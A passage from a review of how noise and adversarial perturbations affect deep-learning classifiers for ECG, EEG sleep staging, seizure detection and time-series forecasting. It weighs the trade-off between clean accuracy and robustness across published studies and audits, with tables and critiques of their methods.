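This is the strongest evidence so far that an ECG classifier can learn to handle noise with almost no loss of accuracy on clean recordings, because the test noise differed from the training noise. It is still no substitute for a test on a watch, because all the device noise came from half a minute of one recording, and keeping only the weak frequencies would have removed any large artifact.

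### Recorded noise and hospital noise

An earlier experiment found a somewhat larger drop in clean accuracy. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) used 2,678 hospital ECGs from three groups: people with atrial fibrillation, healthy people, and people with ST depression, a lowered stretch of the heartbeat trace that can indicate several conditions. They filtered out as much of the existing noise as they could, then made noisy copies with the same MIT-BIH noise recordings, at 5 to 10 dB.

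Their classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs, so they first turned each ECG into one of two kinds of image. The attractor image plots the signal against delayed copies of itself, which shows the shape of the heartbeat but discards the heart rate. The scalogram shows the strength of each frequency over time. The table gives F1 scores with all three types of noise combined. The middle row is calculated from the reported drops.

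| Training and test data | Attractor | Scalogram |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training, clean test | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Clean training, noisy test | about 0.52 | about 0.69 |
| Noisy training, noisy test | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The noise-trained network's F1 score fell by less than 0.05 on clean ECGs. If that is the loss compared with clean training, the break-even share is at most about 28% for attractors and 38% for scalograms. These limits are rough because F1 scores on clean and noisy inputs do not average as accuracies do.

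Two features of the experiment may have increased the loss of clean accuracy. Venton and colleagues retrained only the end of the network, keeping the rest frozen, and trained it only on noisy recordings. This gave the network little chance to learn separate rules for clean and recognisably noisy recordings. The type of picture also mattered. Networks given scalograms lost about half as much accuracy under noise as those given attractors, possibly because the noise occupied different frequencies from the signs of disease.

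*Investigating the Robustness of Deep Learning to Electrocardiogram Noise*, a follow-up by Venton and Aston, compared two sources of noise at three strengths, using scalograms of the same ECGs. "Recorded noise" was again the MIT-BIH noise, which resembles the noise from a person moving about. "Filtered noise" was what the filter had removed from the hospital ECGs, amplified and added back.

At 0 to 5 dB, recorded noise lowered the clean-trained network's F1 score by about 0.3, to roughly 0.5. A network trained on such noise scored about the same at every noise level. Filtered noise lowered the clean-trained network's score by only about 0.1, yet the network trained on it did clearly worse on clean ECGs. Training on filtered noise is therefore much less worthwhile, since it brings a smaller gain on noisy ECGs and a larger loss on clean ones.

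Venton and Aston suggest that the filter left traces of hospital noise in the "clean" recordings, so the network trained on them had already learned to cope with some of it. The filter may also have removed a little of the heartbeat along with the noise. If so, amplifying what it removed would give the network clues to the diagnosis that are missing from the clean ECGs.

Training on filtered noise gave little protection against recorded noise, and vice versa. In both cases the network behaved much like the clean-trained one. A developer who trains on noise collected from patients lying in a ward may therefore gain little when the same patients walk around with a monitor. Khunte and colleagues got better results on unfamiliar noise, perhaps because their four bands covered a wide range of frequencies and training could adjust all of their network's layers.

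A network trained and tested on clean ECGs scored highest, and Venton and Aston conclude that developers should clean both training and input data. But clean recordings are also easier to classify, so this score does not show which network to use on recordings that remain noisy. Venton and Aston also note that filtering can alter ST depression, one of the three conditions in their data.

### Sleep stages and the strength of training noise

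Doctors divide a night's sleep into 30-second periods and label each as wakefulness, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep or one of three depths of non-REM sleep. *REST* (Duggal, Freitas and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to do this from a single EEG channel. It combined adversarial training with a penalty on layers that amplify changes in their input. It also removed 80% of the network's neurons so that the network could run on a phone.

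On Sleep-EDF, a set of recordings from 40 healthy people, strong Gaussian noise lowered the F1 score of a full-sized standard network from 0.67 to 0.39. The robust network scored 0.67 under the same noise. Without noise, it matched a standard network of similar size, so robustness did not measurably reduce performance on clean data. On recordings of 100 people from the Sleep Heart Health Study (SHHS), the robust network again did better under every kind of noise, but the standard network did better without noise.

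Duggal and colleagues attribute the difference to where people slept. They describe SHHS as a study in a sleep centre, whereas Sleep-EDF comes from people's homes, where specialists fitted the electrodes. On this view, the home recordings already contain noise, so a robust network has an advantage even when nobody adds any. They recommend robust models for the home and standard ones for the sleep laboratory.

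The explanation is doubtful, because sleep researchers generally describe SHHS as a home study too, in which participants slept without a technician present. If so, the setting cannot account for the difference. Duggal and colleagues did not measure the noise in either dataset, and inferred that SHHS was cleaner partly from the higher scores on it. But the two datasets also differ in their participants, electrode positions and size.

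Training set size is a plausible alternative explanation. The SHHS training set had about 80,000 periods of sleep, compared with 35,000 for Sleep-EDF, and robust training tends to help most when data are scarce. The result could also be due to chance, because the test sets held a tenth of the participants, or about four people from Sleep-EDF and ten from SHHS.

The kind of error also matters in sleep medicine. On Sleep-EDF, some kinds of noise made the standard networks classify sleep as wakefulness, probably because large fluctuations are typical of a waking EEG. A home monitor with this fault would show poor sleep for people with a loose electrode.

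Duggal and colleagues also trained networks with plain Gaussian noise, which shows the trade-off more clearly. The table shows F1 scores on the recordings they used to choose settings. Noise strength is a multiple of the spread of the training data, and the noisy columns use a strength of 0.3.

| Training noise | Sleep-EDF, clean | Sleep-EDF, noisy | SHHS, clean | SHHS, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
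| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Raising the training noise from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the SHHS score by 0.14 on clean recordings and raises it by 0.53 on noisy ones. As a rough guide, the change is worthwhile if more than about a fifth of recordings are that noisy, or about a quarter for Sleep-EDF.

The network trained on the strongest noise scores 0.74 on noisy SHHS recordings but only 0.55 on clean ones, although the clean ones contain more information. It seems to have learned a rule that only works when noise is present. The CIFAR-10 experiments with a small share of noisy images suggest that including clean copies in the training data would probably have prevented much of the loss on clean recordings.

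### Small datasets, where robustness can raise clean accuracy

When data is scarce, robust training can be useful even for people who only care about clean recordings. Ma and Liang (2020), in *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG*, trained a network to sort ECGs into nine classes, eight of them abnormal, with only 5,905 training recordings. Their adversarial training gave equal weight to clean and attacked recordings. They scaled each lead to run from −1 to 1, so an attack of size 0.01 can shift the signal by up to 1% of its largest value.

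| Largest attack in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at attack size 0.01 | Accuracy at attack size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.005 | 84% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 83% | 64% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 57% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 51% | 43% |

Mild adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and strong adversarial training lowered it by 7 to 17. The network trained on perturbations of size 0.1 did worse against the smaller attacks than the one trained on perturbations of size 0.01. Ma and Liang suggest that very large perturbations push a recording across the true boundary between classes, so its label no longer fits.

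The improvement is less certain than the losses. The test set had 450 recordings, so 3 points are about 14 recordings, and sampling error alone could produce a difference of that size. The improvement is more believable because both mild settings raised clean accuracy, and so did a different method, which limits how strongly noise can affect the network's output relative to the signal. That method scored 83% on clean ECGs and 67% at attack size 0.01.

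Ma and Liang also added random noise, which is closer to what a recording device produces. The adversarially trained networks lost accuracy quickly as the noise grew. The method that limits the effect of noise stayed almost as accurate up to a noise level of 0.2. Another method, which directly penalises steep slopes in the network's output, scored 80% on clean data and still scored above 70% at a noise level of 0.6. Bishop's analysis makes this less surprising, because training with mild random noise is nearly equivalent to penalising slopes. For ordinary noise, such a penalty may be a better choice than adversarial training.

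Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, directly varied the amount of training data in a study of children. They trained networks on 124,265 ECGs from a large children's hospital and on a random tenth of them, to imitate a smaller hospital, then tested on 54,230 ECGs from other patients. Only 2.7% of the ECGs came from children whose left ventricle pumped out 40% of its blood or less, so the smaller training set had roughly 340 positive examples.

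Their adversarial training differs from the usual form in two ways. The attack alters a short code instead of the ECG signal itself, which keeps the changes realistic. The code comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an ECG and then rebuilds it. The attack also targets only the 30% of training ECGs for which the classifier's predictions are least certain.

Adversarial training made little or no difference when the network was trained on all the data. With a tenth of the data, the standard network's AUROC for this condition fell from 0.94 to 0.88, and adversarial training raised it to within 0.03 of the full-data result. The benefit was largest for patients with pacemakers, who made up only about 2% of the data and whose ECGs are dominated by the device's signals. The table shows AUROCs for that group after training on a tenth of the data.

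| Training | Pumps out 40% or less | Pumps out 30% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial, changes made to the raw signal | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial, changes made to the code | 0.73 | 0.67 |

About half the improvement came from adversarial training on the raw signal, and the rest came from realistic changes. In the terms used here, c is negative. The study shows that robust training can make up for a lack of data, but it tested only on ordinary hospital ECGs, so it does not measure g or show whether the detector withstands noise. The small training set also came from the same hospital as the test ECGs, which makes the task easier than it would be for a small hospital with its own equipment and patients.

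These results agree with what Tsipras and colleagues found on small image datasets, and with the theory that training with noise improves clean accuracy mainly when data are scarce.

Robust pretraining can still lower clean accuracy when labels are scarce. *Robust Transfer Learning for Paper ECG Recognition* (2026) tested networks on images of ECGs printed on paper, which have visible degradation instead of electrode noise. The networks first learned from unrelated ECG images and then adapted to predict the patient's sex, using 1% or 10% of that task's training data. MoCo, a standard pretraining method, did better on clean images than the robust method.

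With 1% of the data, MoCo's AUPRC fell by 0.128 under the most severe degradation, and the robust method's by 0.024. The difference between the two falls, 0.104, equals c + g. The robust method scored higher on average across all levels of degradation. With 10% of the data, the falls were 0.118 and 0.034, so ten times as many labels changed each fall by only 0.01. The two pretraining methods may also differ in more than robustness.

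### Strong attacks in recent ECG studies

More recent results for adversarial training at higher strengths are mixed. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, tested several defences on PTB-XL, the collection of hospital ECGs whose noise Wagner and colleagues catalogued. Their attack smooths its changes to resemble natural ECG waves. The table gives F1 scores.

| Method | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
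| Standard training | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Adversarial training | 0.795 | 0.712 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |

CPR, the paper's own method, trains the network to separate the heartbeat from the background and to classify only the heartbeat. The clean scores all lie within 0.01 of one another, which is about as much as repeated training runs varied. Adversarial training raised the score under attack by 0.18 while practically not lowering the clean score, a much better result than Ma and Liang's at high strengths. The test was favourable, since it used the same type of attack as the training. Even randomized smoothing, which lowered clean accuracy by 9 points or more on ImageNet, caused no measurable loss here.

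Moving to a different hospital reduced clean performance far more than any of these defences did. When Jia and Liao applied the networks to a different ECG collection without retraining, the standard network had a clean F1 score of 0.546 and CPR had 0.541. Under attack, they scored 0.392 and 0.437 respectively. For a developer choosing between the two, the clean difference of 0.005 is trivial compared with the drop of about 0.25 that the move caused in both.

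Adversarial training does not always preserve clean performance so well. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) report 71.2% clean accuracy after training on a mixture of attacks, which they present as the best balance among three training strategies. This figure does not give c without the standard network's clean accuracy, and it is not comparable with the F1 scores above. But the result makes it harder to treat the near-zero loss of clean performance in *CPR* as typical.

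The network's design can also affect both clean accuracy and robustness. *TRACE* (2026) describes an ECG classifier trained without added noise or attacks. On two of the collections tested, the classifier scored higher than every other network trained the same way, whether the ECGs were clean, had Gaussian noise or lacked some leads. The researchers fixed all thresholds on clean data, as Khunte and colleagues had done.

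The Gaussian noise in that test was mild, at about 14 dB. The result shows that comparing two published ECG models can produce a negative c for reasons unrelated to noise in training. Because the competing networks have different designs, it does not show how much clean accuracy a single design loses in exchange for robustness.

### A claim of robustness at no cost

Boulanger (2026), in *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight*, makes the most explicit claim that noise training leaves clean accuracy unchanged. The network separates normal from abnormal heartbeats using an ECG and an accelerometer, which measures movement. Boulanger trained it on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which has 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people, and added electrode-motion noise at 24, 12 and 6 dB.

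There is a comparison with clean training, but it consists of one sentence about preliminary experiments, in which "clean" means 24 dB.

| Test noise | Training at 24, 12 and 6 dB | Training at 24 dB only |
|---|---|---|
| 24 dB | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0 dB | 95.0% | 65% |
| −6 dB | 88.0% | 42% |

If the results are taken at face value, c is zero and g is 30 points at 0 dB, so the robust network is the better choice whenever there is noise. About 68% of the beats in the database are normal, so on a test with that mix, a program that called every beat normal would score higher than the 24 dB network in the two noisy rows.

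Much of the gain may come from the accelerometer. The database has no movement data, so Boulanger generated artificial signals that became stronger as the noise did. These signals gave the network a measure of the noise in each recording, much as Hou and Liu's network received the attack size. A version without the accelerometer, trained at the same three noise levels, scored only 63.8% at 0 dB, no better than the 65% for training at 24 dB alone. It scored 95.7% at 24 dB, which would mean a loss of almost 4 points in clean accuracy, although this score appears as 99.3% elsewhere in the paper.

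It is also unclear whether the study kept each patient's beats within a single set. Boulanger states that 34 recordings went into the training set, seven into the validation set and seven into the test set. But the sets contain 76,938, 16,487 and 16,487 beats, which are exactly 70%, 15% and 15% of the total. Whole recordings would be very unlikely to produce such an even split, because people's heart rates differ, whereas randomly dividing individual beats would produce these numbers. The table of errors does not match either set of figures, since it covers 12,994 test beats instead of 16,487.

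If beats from one person appear in both training and test data, a network can score well by recognising that person's heartbeat. Both networks would then come close to 100% on clean beats, and their scores would hide any real difference between them. The reported c of zero is therefore weak evidence, even though it agrees with the better-controlled result of Khunte and colleagues.

Boulanger also tested the network on real movement, using recordings from healthy volunteers with normal heart rhythm. While the volunteers ran, the version without an accelerometer classified 36.2% of their beats as abnormal, compared with 10.4% for the full version. The accelerometer signals were genuine this time, so the sensor seems to help. But the test didn't include a clean-trained network, and because the volunteers had no arrhythmias, it could measure false alarms but not missed disease.

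## Audits and comparisons of finished models

The training experiments compared two versions of the same model. An audit instead adds noise to the test inputs of finished models and measures how much their accuracy drops. Auditors do not need to retrain the models, so they can cover many models and many kinds of noise.

Audits and comparisons of finished models can show whether accurate models are fragile, but not how much clean accuracy would be lost by training for robustness. Two finished models usually differ in design, training data and preprocessing, and any of these could explain why one is more robust to noise. For example, an audit of Khunte and colleagues' standard ECG detector would have shown that its performance drops sharply under noise, but not that noise-augmented training removes most of this drop.

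### Four seizure detectors and 36 disturbances

In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) audited four programs that detect epileptic seizures in EEGs. The programs prepare the signal in different ways, and these differences mattered a great deal.

| Detector | Parameters | Preparation of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | 44 million | Scales each channel, then filters it |
| EEGNet | 1,649 | Filters each channel, then scales it |
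| EEGWaveNet | about 230,000 | Removes fast components, no scaling |
| EventNet | 1.7 million | None |

SeizureTransformer had won an international seizure-detection challenge in 2025. Mohammadi and Zarei trained EEGNet themselves and used released versions of the other three.

The recordings came from three public collections: TUSZ (43 patients, 128 hours), Siena (14 patients, 141 hours) and CHB-MIT (23 patients, mostly children, 983 hours). Mohammadi and Zarei tested a detector on a collection only if it had never trained on that collection's patients and could process its electrode arrangement. Eight of the twelve detector-collection pairs met both conditions.

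Each pair was tested under 36 disturbances. Seventeen changed the recording conditions, for example through poor electrode contact, a detached electrode or a different filter. Thirteen involved either noise, such as random noise, mains hum and brief spikes, or the filters meant to remove it. The other six were adversarial attacks.

The main score was F1 for whole seizures. A detection counted as correct if it overlapped the period from 30 seconds before a seizure to 60 seconds after it. Mohammadi and Zarei called a loss material if F1 fell by at least 0.02 and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

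| Type of disturbance | Combinations tested | Material losses |
|---|---|---|
| Recording conditions | 136 | 34 (25%) |
| Noise | 104 | 23 (22%) |
| Attacks | 48 | 32 (67%) |
| All | 288 | 89 (31%) |

The total of 31% depends on which disturbances Mohammadi and Zarei chose and how strong they made them, so it is not an estimate of how often detectors fail in hospitals. Six of the disturbances changed every pair's F1 by less than 0.02.

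The audit also shows how much the direction of a disturbance matters. Random noise with a tenth of the signal's amplitude lowered F1 by at most 0.03, while an attack of the same relative size lowered it by up to 0.57. This agrees with the theory that random noise rarely points towards a classifier's nearest error.

### How slow electrode noise hides seizures

The most worrying failures came from slow noise, mostly below 1 Hz, which imitates poor or drying contact between electrode and skin. At a peak of 200 microvolts, it cut SeizureTransformer's sensitivity on TUSZ from 0.57 to 0.06. False alarms also fell, from about 17 a day to fewer than one, so the detector would seem to ward staff to be working unusually well.

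The main cause is probably normalisation, the step that puts all recordings on a common scale. SeizureTransformer divides each channel by its standard deviation over the whole recording. Call the standard deviation of the EEG σs and that of the noise σn. If the two are independent, their variances add, so the detector divides by √(σs² + σn²) instead of σs. A later filter removes most of the slow noise, but the EEG has already shrunk. Compared with its size in a clean recording, it reaches the network at a size of

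g = σs / √(σs² + σn²) = (1 + σn²/σs²)^(−1/2)

If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the EEG, the signal shrinks to 1/√5, or about 45%, of its usual size. A seizure shrunk this much can look like ordinary background activity. Mohammadi and Zarei measured the shrinkage on twelve recordings and compared it with the loss of sensitivity on the whole collection.

| Peak of the noise | SeizureTransformer: signal size | SeizureTransformer: change in sensitivity | EEGNet: signal size | EEGNet: change in sensitivity |
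|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microvolts | 74% | −0.18 | 51% | −0.27 |
| 100 microvolts | 49% | −0.38 | 28% | −0.50 |
| 200 microvolts | 27% | −0.52 | 15% | −0.55 |

Normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because EventNet does no scaling and its sensitivity still fell from 0.64 to 0.24. But where normalisation is the cause, fixing it need not reduce clean accuracy, because the seizure keeps its shape and is only too small. A better estimate of the scale could restore its size.

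Mohammadi and Zarei recommend filtering before scaling and using a measure of scale that is less affected by large disturbances. Filtering first is not enough. EEGNet already does this, yet it lost more sensitivity than SeizureTransformer at every noise level. Its filter keeps frequencies from 0.5 to 40 Hz, so it lets through the part of the noise between 0.5 and 1 Hz. The audit did not test any repaired detector, so the effect of these changes on clean accuracy is unknown.

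The test was also severe because the noise affected every electrode throughout the recording, whereas in practice often only a few electrodes have poor contact. Setting two electrodes to zero, a more local fault, lowered F1 by at most 0.13 on TUSZ, although EEGNet's F1 fell by up to 0.29 on Siena.

Other disturbances caused more false alarms instead. Random noise at 5 dB multiplied EventNet's false alarms on Siena by 17. Staff would notice this at once and probably switch the detector off.

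F1 does not measure delays, which matter because doctors treat a convulsive seizure as an emergency once it has lasted five minutes. Under the strongest slow noise, EEGNet detected 10 seizures on TUSZ, down from 196, and its median delay rose by 24 seconds. One attack raised SeizureTransformer's median delay from 9 to 71 seconds.

### Filters and certainty

A filter that helps one detector can harm another. With an extra filter that kept only 0.5 to 40 Hz, EventNet raised 41% fewer false alarms on Siena, and its F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.61. On TUSZ, which resembles EventNet's training data, the same filter lowered F1 by only 0.01. EventNet does no filtering of its own, so part of its trouble with the Siena data, which came from a new hospital, was due to signal components outside that frequency range.

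An extra filter lowered F1 by up to 0.26 for SeizureTransformer and EEGNet, which already filter their inputs. A filter that kept 1 to 40 Hz raised SeizureTransformer's false alarms on TUSZ from 17 to 88 a day. A hospital that changes the filter settings on its EEG machines could therefore worsen a detector's performance without adding any noise.

Auditing a detector at one hospital seems to help predict which disturbances will harm it at another. Mohammadi and Zarei ranked the 36 disturbances by the damage they did and compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Between TUSZ and Siena, the correlation was 0.86 for EEGNet and 0.74 for EventNet, but only 0.42 for EEGWaveNet. Between different detectors on TUSZ, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.71, so an audit of one detector is a less reliable guide to another.

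Ideally, detectors would become less certain when noise made them unreliable. Mohammadi and Zarei tested whether they do by running a network five times on the same recording, each time with random parts of the network switched off. Certainty is 1 if all five runs agree on whether there is a seizure, and it approaches 0 as the votes approach an even split. The method works only for SeizureTransformer and EEGNet, which had 53 material losses between them.

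| Change in certainty | Material losses |
|---|---|
| Fell | 13 |
| Rose | 23 |
| No clear change | 17 |

Certainty often rose because the score averages over the whole recording. When noise hides the seizures, all five runs give the same result, no seizure. Even on clean recordings, nearly every run repeated EEGNet's false alarms. A system that used this measure to decide which recordings to refer to a doctor would probably miss most of these failures.

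The changes were small, usually less than 0.03, and came from only ten patients per collection, so individual results are not very reliable. Another measure of certainty might work better.

### Does clean accuracy predict robustness?

Mohammadi and Zarei conclude that robustness was independent of clean accuracy. The table lists the scores behind this claim in order of clean F1. The "worst F1" column gives the lowest score under any disturbance except an attack.

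| Detector and collection | Clean F1 | Worst F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EventNet, TUSZ | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| SeizureTransformer, TUSZ | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| EEGNet, TUSZ | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| EEGNet, Siena | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| EventNet, Siena | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| EEGWaveNet, TUSZ | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| EEGNet, CHB-MIT | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| EEGWaveNet, Siena | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

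The reported rank correlation between clean F1 and worst F1 is 0.50, meaning that detectors that do better on clean recordings also tend to do better on disturbed ones. But with only eight pairs, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about one time in five. The data are compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a very strong positive one. Three of the detectors also appear more than once, so the table contains less information than eight separate detectors would provide. It is therefore weak evidence about whether clean accuracy predicts robustness.

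The rank correlation between clean F1 and the loss, calculated from the same table, is about 0.74. The more accurate detectors therefore tended to lose more, although they also tended to end up with higher scores. Whether they count as less robust depends on whether robustness means a smaller loss or a higher final score.

A hospital choosing a detector needs to know which one scores higher on the recordings it will have. On TUSZ, EventNet had the highest F1 on clean recordings and under 29 of the 30 non-attack disturbances, all except strong mains hum. EventNet lost a lot of accuracy in some of these tests, but the less accurate detectors did even worse.

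On Siena, the choice is less clear. EEGNet had a higher F1 score than EventNet on clean recordings, 0.51 against 0.46, and also scored higher with 19 of the 30 disturbances. With slow electrode noise of 100 microvolts, EEGNet scored 0.20 and EventNet 0.43. If this were the only noise on site, EventNet would be the better choice once it affected roughly 18% of recordings. With random noise at 5 dB, EEGNet scored 0.18 and EventNet 0.08, so EEGNet would be better however many recordings were affected. These comparisons are approximate, because the F1 score for a mix of clean and noisy recordings is not exactly the weighted average of the separate scores.

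### The floor effect

Accurate models tend to lose more under noise partly because they start from higher scores. EEGWaveNet's clean F1 on Siena was 0.08, so it could not lose more than 0.08. Mohammadi and Zarei point out this floor effect and warn against interpreting small losses as robustness.

The formula from Liu that relates accuracy to stability shows how large the effect can be. With clean accuracy A and stability S, the share of answers that stay the same under noise, it can be rearranged to

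accuracy lost = (1 − S)·(2A − 1)

Suppose noise flips 10% of a binary classifier's answers, whether or not they were right. A model with 95% clean accuracy then falls to 86%, but one with 60% falls only to 58%. The second model loses less because many of the flips correct its mistakes. It is no more stable than the first and is still 28 points less accurate under noise.

If all models had the same stability S, between ½ and 1, the most accurate model would lose the most accuracy under noise and still score highest. Robustness, if measured by how small the loss is, would then correlate negatively with clean accuracy because of arithmetic alone. A more accurate model that scores below a less accurate one under noise is better evidence of fragility. For example, noise that changes 10% of a model's answers lowers its accuracy from 90% to 82%. A model with 95% clean accuracy would score below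 82% only if the noise changed more than about 14% of its answers.

Liu states the formula for any number of classes, assuming that the true classes and the model's answers are evenly balanced. But the proof also assumes that changing a wrong answer always corrects it, and with more than two classes the new answer can also be wrong.

The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that noise changes right and wrong answers equally often. With two classes, the formula is correct whenever this assumption holds, even if the classes are unbalanced. Balanced classes alone are not enough to make the formula correct. The table shows three cases in which noise changes 10% of all answers.

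| Assumption | Model with 95% clean accuracy | Model with 60% clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, right and wrong answers change equally often | 86% | 58% |
| Two classes, wrong answers change three times as often | 88% | 63% |
| Ten classes, equally often, new answer random | 86% | 54% |

The middle row may be closer to real two-class problems, because wrong answers often lie near the decision boundary, as Siedel and colleagues suggest for images. In that case, noise can make a weak model slightly more accurate. With ten classes, noise rarely corrects a wrong answer, and the floor effect is smaller.

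None of the three cases describes a detector that stops reporting seizures. In such a detector, the noise pushes nearly all answers towards "no seizure", so it turns correct detections into misses but does not affect seizures the detector already missed.

### Heart-rhythm models

A comparison of three networks for detecting atrial fibrillation seems to show a clear trade-off. In *An Experimental Study of Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Deep Neural Networks*, Vektarytė, Juškevičius and Bernatavičienė (2026) trained the networks on one collection of day-long ECGs and tested them on another. They added recorded noise with a range between a fifth and twice that of the ECG. The table gives the F1 for ten-second segments, averaged over the two classes.

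| Network | Clean | Muscle noise | Electrode motion | Baseline wander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRhythm | 0.865 | 0.531 | 0.585 | 0.594 |
| MFEGNet | 0.860 | 0.673 | 0.643 | 0.658 |
| MGCNet | 0.787 | 0.627 | 0.634 | 0.603 |

Of the networks compared, CTRhythm scored highest on clean ECGs and lowest under every kind of noise. A floor effect cannot explain this change in ranking. Under muscle noise, CTRhythm's sensitivity fell from 0.73 to 0.17 while its precision stayed above 0.9. Like the seizure detectors under slow noise, it failed by missing cases rather than raising false alarms.

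However, CTRhythm's lead over MFEGNet on clean ECGs is only 0.005, and each network's score varied by about 0.05 between training runs on different groups of patients. The result therefore does not show that MFEGNet's noise-suppression steps reduce its accuracy on clean ECGs. Even if the difference were real, MFEGNet would be the better choice once about 3% of segments had this much muscle noise.

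MGCNet's lower clean score looks more like a real trade-off, but this also depends on segment length. With 30-second segments, MGCNet scored highest on clean ECGs, at 0.841. Vektarytė and colleagues tested noise only with ten-second segments, so it is unclear whether CTRhythm would still be the most affected by noise with longer ones.

Ordinary hospital noise can do much less damage than these tests suggest. In *Benchmarking the Impact of Noise on Deep Learning-Based Classification of Atrial Fibrillation*, Bender, Gemke and colleagues took an existing network trained on more than two million ECGs and ran it on 3,514 recordings from PTB-XL. They compared recordings that an expert had marked as noisy with unmarked ones, rather than adding noise themselves.

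| Fault marked by the expert | Accuracy without marks | Accuracy with this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Static noise | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Bursts of noise | 96.9% | 94.9% |
| Baseline drift | 96.8% | 97.7% |

Noise lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and baseline drift did not lower it at all. The network's large training set probably included many noisy recordings, which would have had an effect similar to training with added noise.

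Overall accuracy understates the harm, because nearly all the errors were missed cases. The published rates imply that the network missed 9.7% of the ECGs with atrial fibrillation that had no noise marks and 14.1% of those that did. Some of this difference may not be due to noise, since the patients with noisy recordings could also have been harder to diagnose.

The kind of noise can also change which model is best. *TRACE* reports results for ten ECG models on clean recordings and on recordings with mild Gaussian noise, slow drift or two of the twelve leads missing. The next table gives the rank correlation between clean F1 and F1 under each disturbance, calculated from these results.

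| Collection | Gaussian noise | Slow drift | Two leads missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | 0.92 | −0.19 | 0.11 |
| Georgia | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.18 |

With ten models, only the value of 0.92 is clearly different from zero. On PTB-XL, mild noise barely changed most models' scores, so their order hardly changed. Drift had a much larger effect. ResNet1D, a standard network, fell from 72.2 to 30.4 out of 100, while ECGFounder, which was pretrained on ten million ECGs, fell only from 71.2 to 66.5.

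ECGFounder scores 1 point lower than ResNet1D on clean recordings and 36 points higher under drift. As a rough guide, it is the better choice if more than about 3% of recordings have such drift. The test added the drift after the filter that would normally remove it, so drift should rarely be a problem on a device with a working filter.

### Forecasters and image classifiers

The strongest claim that accurate models are fragile comes from a study of forecasting models, not classifiers. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models that predict future values of series such as electricity use or temperature. It placed faults in the part of each series that mattered most to the forecast. Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.54. Chance alone would rarely produce a correlation this strong.

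But the measure of robustness behind this figure is the relative increase in error, which is subject to another form of the floor effect. Suppose faults raise one model's error from 0.5 to 100 and another's from 1 to 100. The first model's error has grown 200-fold and the second's only 100-fold, so the first looks less robust, although both now forecast equally badly.

The table below compares the ranks of five of the models. The middle column, calculated from the published averages, ranks them by actual error under faults.

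| Forecaster | Rank by clean error | Rank by error under faults | Rank by relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| TimesFM | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| iTransformer | 3 | 11 | 21 |
| GRU | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Naive | 21 | 18 | 4 |

The Naive model repeats the last value it received. It ranks fourth by relative increase in error, although only three of the 21 models had larger errors under faults. Across all 21 models, the rank correlation with clean accuracy is −0.54 for relative increase and about 0.05 for actual error under faults. A few extreme faults dominate the average errors, so the second figure is also uncertain. Still, it suggests that clean accuracy was a poor predictor of error under faults, not that the more accurate models were generally worse.

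The forecasting models N-BEATS and GRU show a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On clean data, N-BEATS had an average squared error of 0.449, against 0.680 for GRU. Under faults, N-BEATS averaged 21.6 and GRU only 0.775. GRU therefore has the lower overall error if more than about 1% of forecasts involve faults. Zhao and colleagues think GRU is robust because its internal memory smooths out sudden changes in the input.

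The rank correlation between clean and faulted performance depended heavily on the type of fault. It was 0.93 for brief spikes and 0.95 for broken links between variables. These faults typically raised a model's error by 18% at most, which is too little to change the order much. The correlation was 0.03 for a sudden change of regime with missing data and 0.06 for a sensor failure that spreads to other sensors. These faults raised errors by thousands of percent in most models.

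Studies of image classifiers have often found a close positive relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on data from a new source. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on data including photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife, and found that this relationship usually held whatever the models' design or training time. It was weaker for some artificial disturbances of CIFAR-10 and for a collection of tissue images. These exceptions resemble noisy medical recordings more than the wildlife pictures do.

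*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the class, can even make accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data negatively correlated. A flexible model may use nuisance features to memorise faulty training examples, which can do little harm until those features stop behaving as they did in training, and then a lot. Sanyal and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's error on new data must be large when the noise and the nuisance features meet certain conditions.

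The size of the correlation also depends on which models a study includes. Miller and colleagues varied the amount of training data and the length of training, so their comparison included poorly trained models, which tend to do badly on every test. A hospital would normally choose among good models with similar clean scores. The ten ECG models on PTB-XL differed by only 5 points on clean recordings but by 45 points under drift, so a hospital would learn far more from testing them on the expected noise than from their clean ranking.

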